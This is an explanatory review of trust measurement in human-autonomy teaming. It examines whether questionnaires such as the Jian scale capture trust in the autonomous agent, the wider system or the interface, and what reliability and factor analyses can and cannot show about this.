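# What trust measurements in human-autonomy teaming measure: trust in the agent, the system or the interface

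## Trust, and the things a person can trust in a human-autonomy team

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people who work alongside machines that make some decisions of their own, such as uncrewed vehicles, robots and planning software. Much of the research concerns trust, because people leave a useful machine idle if they trust it too little and miss its mistakes if they trust it too much. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate how much they have, but it is often unclear what people had in mind when they gave the rating.

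Suppose an operator supervises an uncrewed ground vehicle through a control screen. The vehicle plans its own supply routes and reports its position by radio, and the screen shows it as a marker on a map. After an hour, the operator rates trust in "the vehicle" at 3 out of 10. The route planner may have sent the vehicle into soft ground. Or the planner may have done well, but the radio link dropped twice and left the vehicle standing. Or the map may have run twenty seconds late, so that the vehicle seemed to miss turns it had taken. These faults need different repairs (new planning software, a better radio or faster display software), and each repair would fix only one of them. Since any of the three faults could produce a 3, the rating alone doesn't show which repair is needed.

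### Trust, trustworthiness and dependence

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and much later work uses this definition. For example, the operator of a vehicle carrying supplies faces uncertainty because they cannot see the ground it is crossing, and is vulnerable because the supplies may not arrive. An operator who could see everything, or had nothing to lose, would not need trust. "Agent" here means any automation or person that acts on someone's behalf, so each study has to specify the object of trust, meaning the thing the trust is directed at.

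Lee and See define trust as an attitude, following a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Dependence on the machine is a behaviour in this scheme. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's rival definition, written in 1995 for trust inside organisations, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See object to defining trust as an intention or behaviour because workload, situation awareness and self-confidence also affect what people do, and a researcher who equates trust with behaviour cannot separate their effects from the effect of trust.

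*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the thing trusted, from trust, an attitude of the person. Perceived trustworthiness, the person's estimate of that property, comes between the two. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of trust measures, treats it as a separate step.

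In the case of the ground vehicle, the planner's trustworthiness, the operator's trust in it and the operator's dependence on it can all differ. Suppose the planner is excellent and only the map is faulty. The planner's trustworthiness is high, but the operator's trust in it is low. The operator may still let the vehicle drive itself all afternoon, because two other vehicles need attention and steering by hand takes too long. A log of the session would then show heavy dependence on a machine that the operator distrusts. Baltes and colleagues point to the same pattern among software developers, many of whom doubt the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. They therefore object to studies that measure trust by the rate at which developers accept generated code. Conversely, an operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on.

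Dependence takes two forms. Reliance, in the strict sense, means leaving the machine alone while it raises no alarm. Compliance means acting on its alerts or advice. The operator relies on the vehicle by watching it drive without intervening, and complies by approving a detour it proposes. A committee of the US National Academies, in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), found that many studies of system performance define trust as either reliance or compliance.

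Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers call trust *well-grounded* when it matches the facts and *justified* when it rests on good evidence. Trust can be one without the other, as in their example of a person who trusts because of performance reports that turn out to be forged. Distrust caused by the lagging map is also justified but not well-grounded. The operator distrusts a good planner on evidence that any sensible operator would accept, so telling the operator to be more reasonable would not help.

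### Agent, system and interface

The agent is the part of the machine that perceives, decides and acts with some independence in a role of its own. In the example, it is the software that plans the route and drives. This definition is narrower than Lee and See's and close to the one in *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* (Funke, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), which reserves the word for intelligent systems that observe their environment, act on it and direct their activity toward goals. The system is the agent plus the sensors, links, other machines, people and procedures it works with. The interface is the displays, controls, voices and explanations through which the operator sees and directs the agent.

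Lee and See called the object of trust the "focus of trust" and arranged the possible objects by level of detail, from an overall system of automation down to one mode of one controller. They had some reason to think the levels differ in kind. In workplace research, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how much support and justice they saw in it, even though the supervisor is part of the organisation. That evidence concerns people, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation.

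The interface is separate from this scale of detail. In Lee and See's model, it sits between the automation and the person's beliefs, because observing the automation directly is often impractical or impossible. The operator sees the route planner's work only through a marker on a map, so any fault in the planner, the radio or the map software appears as a problem with that marker.

The agent, the system and the interface can be hard to separate. A weak radio link can make the map lag, so a system fault and an interface fault look the same to the operator. If the screen reads "detour: ground ahead too soft", the planner supplied the reason and the display supplied the wording and timing, so an operator who finds the message unconvincing may be doubting either. A muddy camera can also make the planner plan badly even when its reasoning is sound, so a system fault can look like a fault in the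 agent.

In a harder case described by the National Academies committee, an AI system may lose people's trust while performing well, because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. For example, the ground vehicle might leave a good road after a second vehicle reports an obstacle. If the operator's screen does not show the report, the operator will see only a wrong turn. The committee would describe this as a misalignment of goals, though a designer could as easily call it a gap in the display. No definition will settle every such case, but researchers can test which repair would raise the trust rating.

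### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past, such as how reliably the vehicle has arrived. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An operator who knows that the planner weighs slope against distance has this kind of information. *Purpose* is why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. A planner made for roads gives weaker grounds for trust in a forest, even if its record is good.

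People can draw on the bases of trust in any order. Trust between people often starts with experience of what the other person does and only later becomes faith. With automation, the order can be reversed. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they had any record of its performance to judge. People also infer one basis from another, for example by guessing the algorithm from the automation's behaviour, or the behaviour from the designer's intent.

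Some evidence suggests that operators can distinguish between the bases of trust when asked. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray had participants rate their trust on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance affected the performance ratings most, while the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

The basis of trust also affects what a person trusts. Lee and See argue that when trust rests on process, its object is the agent itself, whose lasting qualities a person infers from what it does, rather than any single action. Trust based on performance depends more on everything around the agent, because the operator learns of the vehicle's arrivals and missed turns through the radio and the map. Lee and See also argue that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, so an operator who trusts the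 vehicle because of its purpose may be trusting the people who made it.

### How well trust fits its object

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds this capability is called overtrust and can lead to misuse, while too little trust, or distrust, can lead to disuse. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the planner finds a usable route on 95 of 100 attempts on roads and 60 of 100 in woodland. An operator who rates their trust in it as 9 on roads and 5 in woodland shows good resolution. Ratings of 7 and 6 would show poor resolution because they barely reflect the difference in capability.

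*Specificity* concerns the object of trust. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust follows the capability of particular functions and modes, and low when it reflects the capability of the system as a whole, which is close to what later experimenters call system-wide trust. An operator with high functional specificity would trust the planner, distrust the radio and be able to say so. This depends partly on the screen, since separate indicators for the planner, link and map data let the operator judge each one, while a single green light marked "vehicle" combines them.

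Trust also has temporal specificity, which is the degree to which it follows capability from moment to moment. Lee and Moray modelled changes in trust with a first-order differential equation. In this kind of model, a fault has its largest effect immediately, and the effect then fades exponentially at a rate set by a time constant. The equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance, so the lag matters. If the radio fails for two minutes at noon, the failure may still affect a trust rating at half past twelve, even though the link is working again and the operator believes the question is about the planner.

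Whether an operator's trust is well calibrated depends on what the operator is trusting. A rating of 3 out of 10 is too low for a planner that chose every route correctly, but it may be exactly right for a vehicle-and-radio combination that stood still for half the afternoon. Muir and Moray found that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour. We therefore cannot treat a single rating as an average of the operator's trust in each component, because one bad component could determine the whole score.

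### Teams and single aids

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one autonomous agent, with distinct, interdependent roles and a shared goal. The criteria used in a review of 76 experiments, which McNeese lists in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, also require the agent to have a significant degree of agency. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the example of a pilot to explain the difference between automation and autonomy. The pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, although the pilot's life depends on both machines. The autopilot performs a fixed task that the pilot can check, whereas working with the drone means giving up control and believing that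 it will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends partly on who is judging, since both are algorithms.

Kohn and colleagues limit their review to the simpler arrangement of one operator supervising one or more automated agents. They leave out teams because teams involve distinct roles and interdependence, and because earlier research had found empirical differences between the two arrangements. They also treat the automation as a single thing or as a collective, which sets aside the question of trust in its separate parts. Their recommendations apply mainly to this setting. The ground vehicle described so far fits this setting. It would become a teammate if it scouted ahead of a patrol and decided for itself when to send a warning, and if the patrol could not move until it reported. The operator would then have more to trust, including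 the other soldiers and the patrol as a whole. Lee and See also foresaw what they call meta trust, which is confidence that a colleague's trust in the automation is appropriate.

In practice, researchers do not consistently distinguish teams from operators using aids. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers on "human-AI teams". Thirty-four of the papers paired one human with one AI. In the largest cluster, of 18 studies, an AI assisted one person by turns. Typically the AI made a recommendation and the person made the final decision, as when a participant adjusts a machine's estimate of a house price. Only 11 studies were in the cluster where three or more members worked as a unit in separate roles, such as an AI navigator with a human pilot and a human photographer. No study combined several people with several AIs. A single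 author did the coding, and the search covered only the phrase "human-AI team", so the proportions are rough for human-autonomy research as a whole. Still, a published result about trust in an AI "teammate" may well come from a setting that Kohn and colleagues would count as one operator with one aid.

Researchers often ask whether an autonomous system is a tool or a teammate. Ten researchers, including Greta Ontrup and Magdalena Wischnewski, argued at the BritCHI conference in November 2026 that this choice merges three questions. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre where Ontrup and Wischnewski work, lists them as what the system does and how independently (functional), what role and responsibility it ought to have (normative), and how people perceive and treat it (experiential). Trust belongs to the experiential question. The ground vehicle may choose every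 route unaided while regulations hold the operator responsible for all of them, and the operator may think of it as a colleague or a tool. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but its distinction implies that an operator's high trust rating is not evidence that the vehicle is doing a teammate's work.

### Three kinds of measure

Self-report measures ask people to state their trust or their beliefs about the machine, usually on a numbered scale. Behavioural measures record what people do with the machine, such as how often they accept its advice, check its work or take over control. Physiological measures record bodily signals, such as skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, from which researchers try to infer trust. The operator's skin conductance might well jump when the marker freezes on the map, whether the vehicle has stopped, the radio link has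 dropped or the screen has stalled.

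## What the questionnaire items ask about

Most trust questionnaires consist of short statements or questions that usually pair a noun with a quality, as in "The system is dependable". The noun names the object of trust, and the quality can narrow it further because some qualities apply only to certain things. A radio link can be dependable, for example, but not underhanded. The wording is therefore evidence about what a score can reflect, although respondents may not read the words as the researchers intended.

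### The Jian scale

Kohn and colleagues found that, among measures with a cited source, researchers most often use a 12-item scale published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, also single it out for its popularity. All 12 items contain the words "the system". Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse-score the five negative items and average all 12.

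Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built their scale from people's judgments of words, as they describe in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). They objected that earlier questionnaires rested on researchers' own theories, and that nobody had tested whether ideas about trust between people also applied to machines. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words. Another 120 people then rated how closely each of the 96 remaining words related to trust or distrust. Some of them thought about trust in general, some about trust between people and some about trust in automated systems. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 words most strongly related to trust or distrust.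 The researchers used cluster analysis to group the words that people judged similar, and wrote one statement for each of the 12 groups they found for automated systems.

Participants did all this without using or watching a machine. They rated words while thinking of automated systems in general, and "the system" appeared only when the researchers turned the groups of words into sentences. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, criticise the researchers for testing words rather than statements, not reporting how they turned the words into statements, and never defining trust (entry on the Jian scale, 2025).

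Jian and colleagues stated that they developed their scale to measure a "non-directed" feeling of trust in automated systems, not trust in a specific system that participants had experienced. They hoped this general feeling would provide a baseline for predicting trust in a particular system. But under the form's instructions, respondents report their "impression of the system while operating a machine". This wording suggests one particular system and leaves unclear whether the system and the machine are the same thing.

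Later researchers have applied the scale to particular products. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes the items as designed to assess trust in specific automated systems, and its participants rated a system they had read about in a short scenario. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) recounts a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a constant distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Trust on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers had read the section of the owner's manual on cruise control, so they had good reason to take "the system" to mean that one function. But drivers sometimes have to take back control because of the sensors' limits, and a driver who disliked this could have been rating the sensors, the control software or both.

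The qualities in the scale are as mixed as its uses. "Deceptive", "underhanded" and "integrity" suit an agent with intentions, while "reliable" and "dependable" also suit a simple machine such as a pump. Yet the item "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that included honesty, friendship and love, and "The system is dependable" represents fidelity and loyalty. Jian and colleagues found that people grouped the words in much the same way whether they were thinking about people or machines, and concluded that the concept of trust is similar for both. But participants had no machine to judge, so they may have rated only what the words mean in English, where "lie" and "deception" are close in meaning whether the rater is thinking of a person or a machine.

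Some items concern the respondent more than the machine. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises the trust score, even if the operator is familiar with it because they have learned that the radio fails every afternoon. The evidence for including familiarity was mixed. The seven students judged the word unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept it for continuity with earlier questionnaires. In the larger study, it was among the five words most related to trust in automated systems.

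The operator of the ground vehicle might call the system deceptive on this form because the delayed map shows the vehicle where it no longer is. The same operator might call the system unreliable because the radio dropped, but still feel confident in it because the planner chose good routes. These answers concern the interface, the wider system and the agent respectively, although the items all refer to "the system". One item combines several objects, since it asks about suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or outputs". The intent could belong to the agent or its designers, the action to the vehicle, and the output to the screen.

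Negatively worded items that do not fit the machine can also raise the trust score. An operator who thinks that software cannot deceive anyone will probably mark 1 for "deceptive" and "underhanded", since the form has no "not applicable" option. After reversal, each 1 becomes a 7, the highest possible trust. If the other ten items all score 3, the average is 3.67, when it would be 3 without those two items. Gutzwiller and colleagues examined the scale for a bias towards positive answers, and reversed items that do not fit the machine could contribute to one.

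### A scale that names the parts

Yagoda and Gillan took a very different approach in a 2012 paper called "You want me to trust a ROBOT?". Their items appear in the HRI Scale Database's *HRI trust scale*, which gives their number as 36 but lists 37 statements. None contains the word "robot". Sorted by what they name, they fall into these groups:

- Four name individual people: the operator, a human team member, the supervisor and a subject matter expert.
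- Nine concern the team, including its communication, planning and leadership.
- Seven concern the operation, the task and the physical and social environment.
- Five concern the respondent's own skills, knowledge and experience.
- Four concern feedback about the task.
- Eight concern the machine and its controls, including the user interface, sensor data, signal, navigation and end effectors (a robot's grippers or tools).

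The scale covers most of what "system" means in human-autonomy teaming, including the people, but only the item on navigation comes close to covering the agent's decisions.

A total over these items would be hard to interpret. Suppose an operator rates every item 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the route planner then fails so badly that the operator's rating for navigation drops to 1, the average falls from 6 to 5.86. If the planner instead works well but the operator becomes slightly less happy with the team and lowers each of the nine team items by one point, the average falls to 5.76. Slight unhappiness with the team would therefore lower the score for "trust in the robot" by almost twice as much as a complete loss of trust in its navigation.

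The blank form, reproduced as *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale*, lets respondents mark items "N/A", which is sensible but changes which items an average covers. An operator working alone might skip the 15 items that mention other people or the team. With 22 items left, the same navigation failure would lower the average by 0.23 points instead of 0.14. Two operators with the same opinion of the planner could then get different scores because only one of them works with other people.

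The scale is more useful than the Jian scale for the ground vehicle, though, if researchers read it item by item. A low rating for navigation would point to the planner, a low rating for the signal to the radio, and a low rating for the user interface to the map. The operator could still blame the wrong part, since all three faults show up on the same screen, but the researcher would at least know which part the operator blamed.

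The definition of trust behind the scale also leaves unclear what is being trusted. It refers to information about the ability of "the trustee" to achieve specific goals, as if there were only one. The HRI Scale Database's reviewers concluded that the final items do not capture the definition, but still rated the scale at 77%, compared with 46% for the Jian scale. Their 13 checks include whether researchers defined the construct and tested the scale's structure and validity, but not whether the items all ask about the same object of trust.

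Few of the other questionnaires include items about human colleagues. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that surveys developed to measure trust in people or in automation may miss what is specific to human-autonomy teams.

### Developers, robots and teammates

Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 items, some of which the HRI Scale Database reprints in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Several items describe "the system", but two are about "the developers", including whether they are trustworthy. Lee and See had argued that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and these two items let respondents judge the designers separately from the system. Another item, "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", measures a person's general propensity to trust automation, which repairing a particular system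 would not change.

Even Körber's items about "the system" differ in what they describe. The item on whether it interprets situations correctly concerns the agent, while answers to the item on whether its state was always clear depend heavily on the interface. With the late map and a good planner, an operator could reasonably rate the agent high and the display low. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers can analyse each of Körber's subscales separately, and that studies have tended to use those on reliability and on trust itself. If researchers instead combine all 19 items into an overall score, an operator who respects the developers but distrusts the planner could get the same score as one who holds the opposite views.

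The same mixture appears in an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, which measures trust in computer systems that help people make decisions. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* lists its 25 items. Some are about the quality of the system's methods, and others are about how easy the system is to follow. Five are about attachment, such as whether the respondent would feel a loss without the system. Kohn and colleagues note that researchers often average all 25. A respondent who is attached to a mediocre system would therefore get a fairly high trust score.

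Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI is more specific about what is being rated. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time "this robot" will behave in each of 40 ways. These estimates are forecasts of the robot's conduct, so they are closer to perceived trustworthiness than to an attitude. "This robot" also refers to the whole machine, not just the agent inside it. The items include needing frequent maintenance, which depends on motors and wheels, and telling friend from foe, which depends on sensors and judgement. Others concern being conscious, being lifelike and keeping classified information secure. A shorter version has 14 items, which Kohn and colleagues consider better suited to automation without a body. It drops most of the social qualities but keeps items on giving feedback and communicating with people. For the ground vehicle, low ratings on those two items could result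 from problems with the planner, the radio or the screen.

Other questionnaires name the machine by its role. A set of questions by Ross, also printed in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, asks about "Teammate A" in a search-and-rescue task. The letter shows which of several possible partners the researcher means. But "teammate" suggests a colleague, and the word might change the answers of a respondent who had thought of the aid as a tool.

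The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has 16 items covering performance and moral qualities. Its developers designed it for robots, and according to Kohn and colleagues, they consider performance central to trust in automation and the moral qualities a better fit for robots. Respondents can skip any item that does not apply to the agent. An operator who thinks software cannot deceive anyone therefore does not have to express this as high trust, as they would on the Jian scale. An operator who answers the performance items but skips the moral ones is probably treating the vehicle as a device. However, when people skip different items, their scores are averages of different qualities.

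The table shows how often the noun and the quality point to different things.

| Item | Questionnaire | Noun in the item | What the quality mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system is capable of interpreting situations correctly" | Körber | the system | Agent |
| "The system state was always clear to me" | Körber | the system | Interface |
| "The user interface is reliable" | Yagoda and Gillan | the user interface | Interface |
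| "The sensor data is dependable" | Yagoda and Gillan | the sensor data | Wider system |
| "Require frequent maintenance" | Schaefer | this robot | Wider system |
| "The developers are trustworthy" | Körber | the developers | Makers |
| "The supervisor is dependable" | Yagoda and Gillan | the supervisor | Other people |
| "I like using the system for decision making" | Madsen and Gregor | the system | Respondent |
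| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian | the system | Respondent |

Reviews of trust questionnaires have mostly sorted items by the quality they ask about, such as performance or integrity, instead of by the object of trust. *Measuring trust* (Alsaid, Li and colleagues, 2023) used software to compare the meanings of 626 items from 46 questionnaires on trust in automation, people and online shops. It first deleted words for the person trusting or the thing trusted, such as "user", "system", "product" and "technology", on the grounds that they were very frequent and did little to distinguish concepts of trust. That was reasonable for a map of concepts, but it removed the words that identify the object. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) coded 263 items from 63 recent studies as concerning performance, benevolence, integrity or overall trust. An item on a robot's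 performance and an item on the performance of its display would fall into the same category.

### Single questions

Many researchers use none of these scales. Kohn and colleagues found that custom scales, which researchers write themselves or use without citing a source, are the most common way of measuring trust in automation. Many consist of one question, such as "how much do you trust the AI system?". A single question is quick, so researchers can repeat it throughout a task and see when trust changes. It also records one opinion instead of averaging opinions about developers, displays and colleagues.

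The respondent still has to decide what that opinion is about. "The AI system" could mean the model that produces an answer, the application around it or the service that a company provides. Kohn and colleagues regard such questions as functionally similar to one that Lee and Moray used in 1994: "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" But Lee and Moray's question shows that even a short questionnaire can be more specific about what is being rated. It names one controller of one pump, so a respondent who was annoyed by another part of the plant had a clear reason to leave that annoyance out of the rating.

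Muir and Moray paired a single rating of trust with a question about how confident the respondent was in that rating. Many later researchers have dropped the second question. It might have been useful here, because an operator who cannot tell whether the planner or the radio failed has good reason to be unsure how to rate "the vehicle".

### Replacing "the system" with another noun

Researchers who use a published scale often replace "the system" with the name of whatever they are studying. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of British railway signallers, did this with statements from several earlier questionnaires. The signallers worked with ARS, software that sets routes for trains. Where Muir had asked how far people could count on "the system" to do its job, the signallers rated the statement "I can count on ARS to do its job". The study also added a final statement, "I trust ARS". Using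 the name probably made the statements clearer, since the signallers already used it at work, but the statements were still not all about the same thing. One is about ARS's competence at signalling trains, and another is about whether it gives explicit information on its intended actions, which also depends on the signaller's display.

An item can still be ambiguous when a more specific noun replaces "the system". In a questionnaire by Chien and colleagues, one item is about whether GPS is user-friendly, and another is about whether it uses appropriate methods to reach decisions. Strictly, GPS is a network of satellites that lets a receiver work out its location, but most people use the name for the navigation app that displays a map and chooses a route. Respondents could therefore be rating the satellites, the route-finding or the screen.

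An experiment on pointing gestures gives direct evidence that people interpret "the system" differently. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, showed 106 students videos of a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a three-fingered gripper coming out from behind a white curtain and pointing towards one of two toy boxes. Participants then completed the Jian scale. In pilot tests with the human hand, some people had taken "the system" to mean the stage setup instead of the hand and arm. The researchers therefore replaced "system" with "arm" for all three groups, so that the scores would not measure trust in the setup.

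Merwin and colleagues do not report how many people misread the word. The problem arose with a human arm, which few people would call a system, and operators of a vehicle would have less reason to be confused. The new word also fits some items poorly. An arm can be reliable, but it is odd to ask whether an arm has integrity, especially when the real question might be whether the person it belongs to is honest. The wording of the answers also changed, from "not at all" and "extremely" to degrees of disagreement and agreement, so scores from this version are not strictly comparable with scores from the original.

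In the most recent review of such changes, *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"*, Gutzwiller, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) warn that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Merwin and colleagues cite the review for its finding that researchers often replace "system" in the Jian scale and for its advice not to modify the items. They changed the noun anyway because their pilot participants had been judging the wrong thing.

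The advice is sound as a default, since evidence about one wording may not hold for another. But it assumes that the original wording measures trust in the intended object, and how the Jian scale was built gives little support for that. Jian and colleagues tested single words without reference to a particular machine, and called for later experiments to validate the scale. If respondents read "the system" as the stage, the unaltered item measures trust in the wrong object.

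### Whether the noun should be vague

One advantage of vague wording is that researchers can use the same items for a car, a robot and a medical program. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) chose the Jian scale "because of its generality", after noting that other scales had been developed for very specific domains. Razin and Feigh (2023) report that trust concepts, models and questionnaires have proliferated, and that many are poorly validated. Comparing results would be even harder if every laboratory also chose its own noun for the thing being trusted.

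A vague noun also lets people judge the system as a whole. The operator of the ground vehicle needs the supplies to arrive, and they will not arrive if the planner, the radio or the wheels fail. Trust in the whole system may therefore matter most when the operator chooses between sending the vehicle and sending a human driver. The operator may also be unable to tell the parts apart. Someone who has seen only a late marker on a map would have to guess how to rate "the route planner", and the precise question would make the guess look like knowledge.

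However, using the same wording helps comparison less than it seems to. In the studies above, "the system" meant a cruise control function, a program described in a scenario and, for a few pilot participants, a stage. If trust averages 5 in one study and 4 in another, the difference may come from what people were rating rather than how much they trusted it. Items with the same wording measure trust in the same thing only if respondents interpret the wording the same way, and researchers rarely ask them how they interpret it.

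Items that let respondents judge the whole system have a similar problem, because respondents may judge only part of it. One operator might weigh the planner, the radio and the map together, while another thinks only about the radio because it failed most recently. A researcher might be able to use both ratings as they are to predict whether operators will send the vehicle again, but could not treat them as judgements of the same thing.

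## What statistical validation shows about the object of trust

Researchers usually test a trust questionnaire statistically and call it valid if it does well, without asking respondents how they read "the system". In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) looked for such tests in research on trust in machines and identified 62 distinct questionnaires from 173 experiments. About 24% of the questionnaires came with no statistical test, and another 24% came only with a figure for internal consistency. The rest had more statistical evidence, but a questionnaire can do well on all the usual tests without researchers learning what respondents were rating.

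### Internal consistency

Internal consistency is how closely the answers to a scale's items go together. If operators who find the ground vehicle reliable also tend to find it dependable, those two items are consistent. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which has a simple form when the answers to every item are equally spread out:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.55 have an alpha of 0.94. Three items would need an average correlation of about 0.84 to reach the same alpha. Razin and Feigh look for at least 0.7 in an experimental scale and 0.8 in an established one. They regard values above 0.95, or even above 0.9, as a sign that the items repeat each other.

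Alpha can be high even when respondents are rating different things. Suppose 100 operators rate the ground vehicle, and half take "the system" to mean the route planner while the other half take it to mean the radio. Operators who like the part they have in mind will rate it favourably on most items, and those who dislike it will rate it unfavourably. Because each person's answers are consistent across items, alpha can be as high as if all 100 had rated the planner.

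The same items can reach an acceptable alpha when they measure trust in different objects. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used one three-item measure for trust in a human adviser, in an AI, and in the two together, and alpha was above 0.70 in all three cases.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together and attributes each group to an unobserved variable, called a factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If two items load on a single factor at 0.9 and 0.8, and nothing else connects them, their answers should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher derives the factors from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies them in advance and checks the fit. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*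 (2026) reports both for its scale, with an exploratory analysis of answers from 455 people and a confirmatory analysis of answers from another 479 that compared a three-factor model with a one-factor model.

Factor analysis could in principle separate objects of trust. A questionnaire with several items about the planner and several about the radio should produce two factors, provided that some operators trust the planner and distrust the radio, or the reverse. Yagoda and Gillan's *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* has items of this sort. But the method depends on differences between operators. If a radio failure lowers every operator's ratings by two points, the correlations don't change.

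Factor analysis can show much less about the object of trust in the Jian scale, since every item refers to "the system". Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, pooled Jian ratings from six experiments by the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulated environment, and also supervised a vehicle driving through it. They completed the scale after each trial. After removing incomplete and careless forms, the researchers had 503 submissions from 91 people. They analysed all 503, and then only the first from each person, in case people with many submissions were dominating the result.

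Both analyses produced two factors, which Wright and colleagues call distrust and trust. In the full set, the five negative items loaded on distrust at 0.71 to 0.87, and the seven positive items loaded on trust at 0.62 to 0.93. With the negative items reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56 in the full set and 0.69 in the smaller one, so they are related but not identical. An earlier analysis by Spain and colleagues, with 60 students, found the same division. Wright and colleagues also cite chi-square tests as evidence that the two-factor model fits well, but both tests were statistically significant, which normally counts against a model.

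These factors separate favourable items from unfavourable ones. "The system is deceptive" fits an agent with intentions, while a "harmful or injurious outcome" could come from any part of the vehicle, but both items are unfavourable and load on distrust. The participants had at least two things to trust, the agent that identified targets and the vehicle that drove, but no item named either one and no factor corresponded to either.

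Even the split between trust and distrust may partly result from the questionnaire's design. The five negative items come first, in a block. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this habit alone makes items of the same tone correlate. Razin and Feigh advise caution about any factor that only separates positive items from negative ones.

### Reanalysing a transparency experiment

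Wright and colleagues then tried out the two factors on an experiment in which 20 participants and an agent judged whether people in a simulation were potential threats. Each participant completed four scenarios:

- The agent gave no reasons for its classifications.
- The agent showed its reasoning.
- The agent showed its reasoning and what it had inferred from the participant's input.
- The agent showed its reasoning, and the participant filled in whatever was missing before making a judgement.

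In the four scenarios, average trust was 4.67, 4.97, 5.16 and 4.50 out of 7, and average distrust was 2.42, 2.23, 2.14 and 2.55. When the researchers combined all 12 items in the usual way, trust was significantly lower in the fourth scenario than in the second or third. When they scored the trust and distrust items separately, the fall in trust between the third and fourth scenarios only approached significance, and distrust did not change significantly.

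The researchers put more weight on an interaction, in which the gap between trust and distrust differed across scenarios. This is weak evidence that the two are separate, because the same interaction would appear if they were opposite ends of one scale. The gap would then widen whenever trust rose and narrow whenever it fell.

Neither way of scoring shows what people trusted less in the fourth scenario. They may have lost confidence in an agent that needed help with its reasoning, or they may have disliked the extra work at the screen. A separate question about how reliable the agent seemed gives better evidence of what people trusted. Answers to it correlated significantly with the trust items in all four scenarios, but with the distrust items only in the first. The trust items therefore probably reflect opinions of the agent to some extent. But the researchers did not compare them with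 a matching question about the display, so the items might reflect opinions of the display just as strongly.

### Two scales that barely agree

In 2017 Chancey and colleagues adapted Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire to fit Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared this scale with the Jian scale, using ratings from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. The students did a tracking task with a joystick while an imperfect automated aid alerted them to problems on a set of gauges. Each student rated the aid several times, so the researchers used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people from changes in one person's ratings across trials.

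Both scales had the expected factors, but they were only weakly related to each other. The Jian trust items predicted ratings of performance, process and purpose with small to medium effects, while the distrust items predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the scales probably measure different constructs, and that researchers should not use the Jian scale to test arguments based on Lee and See's theory.

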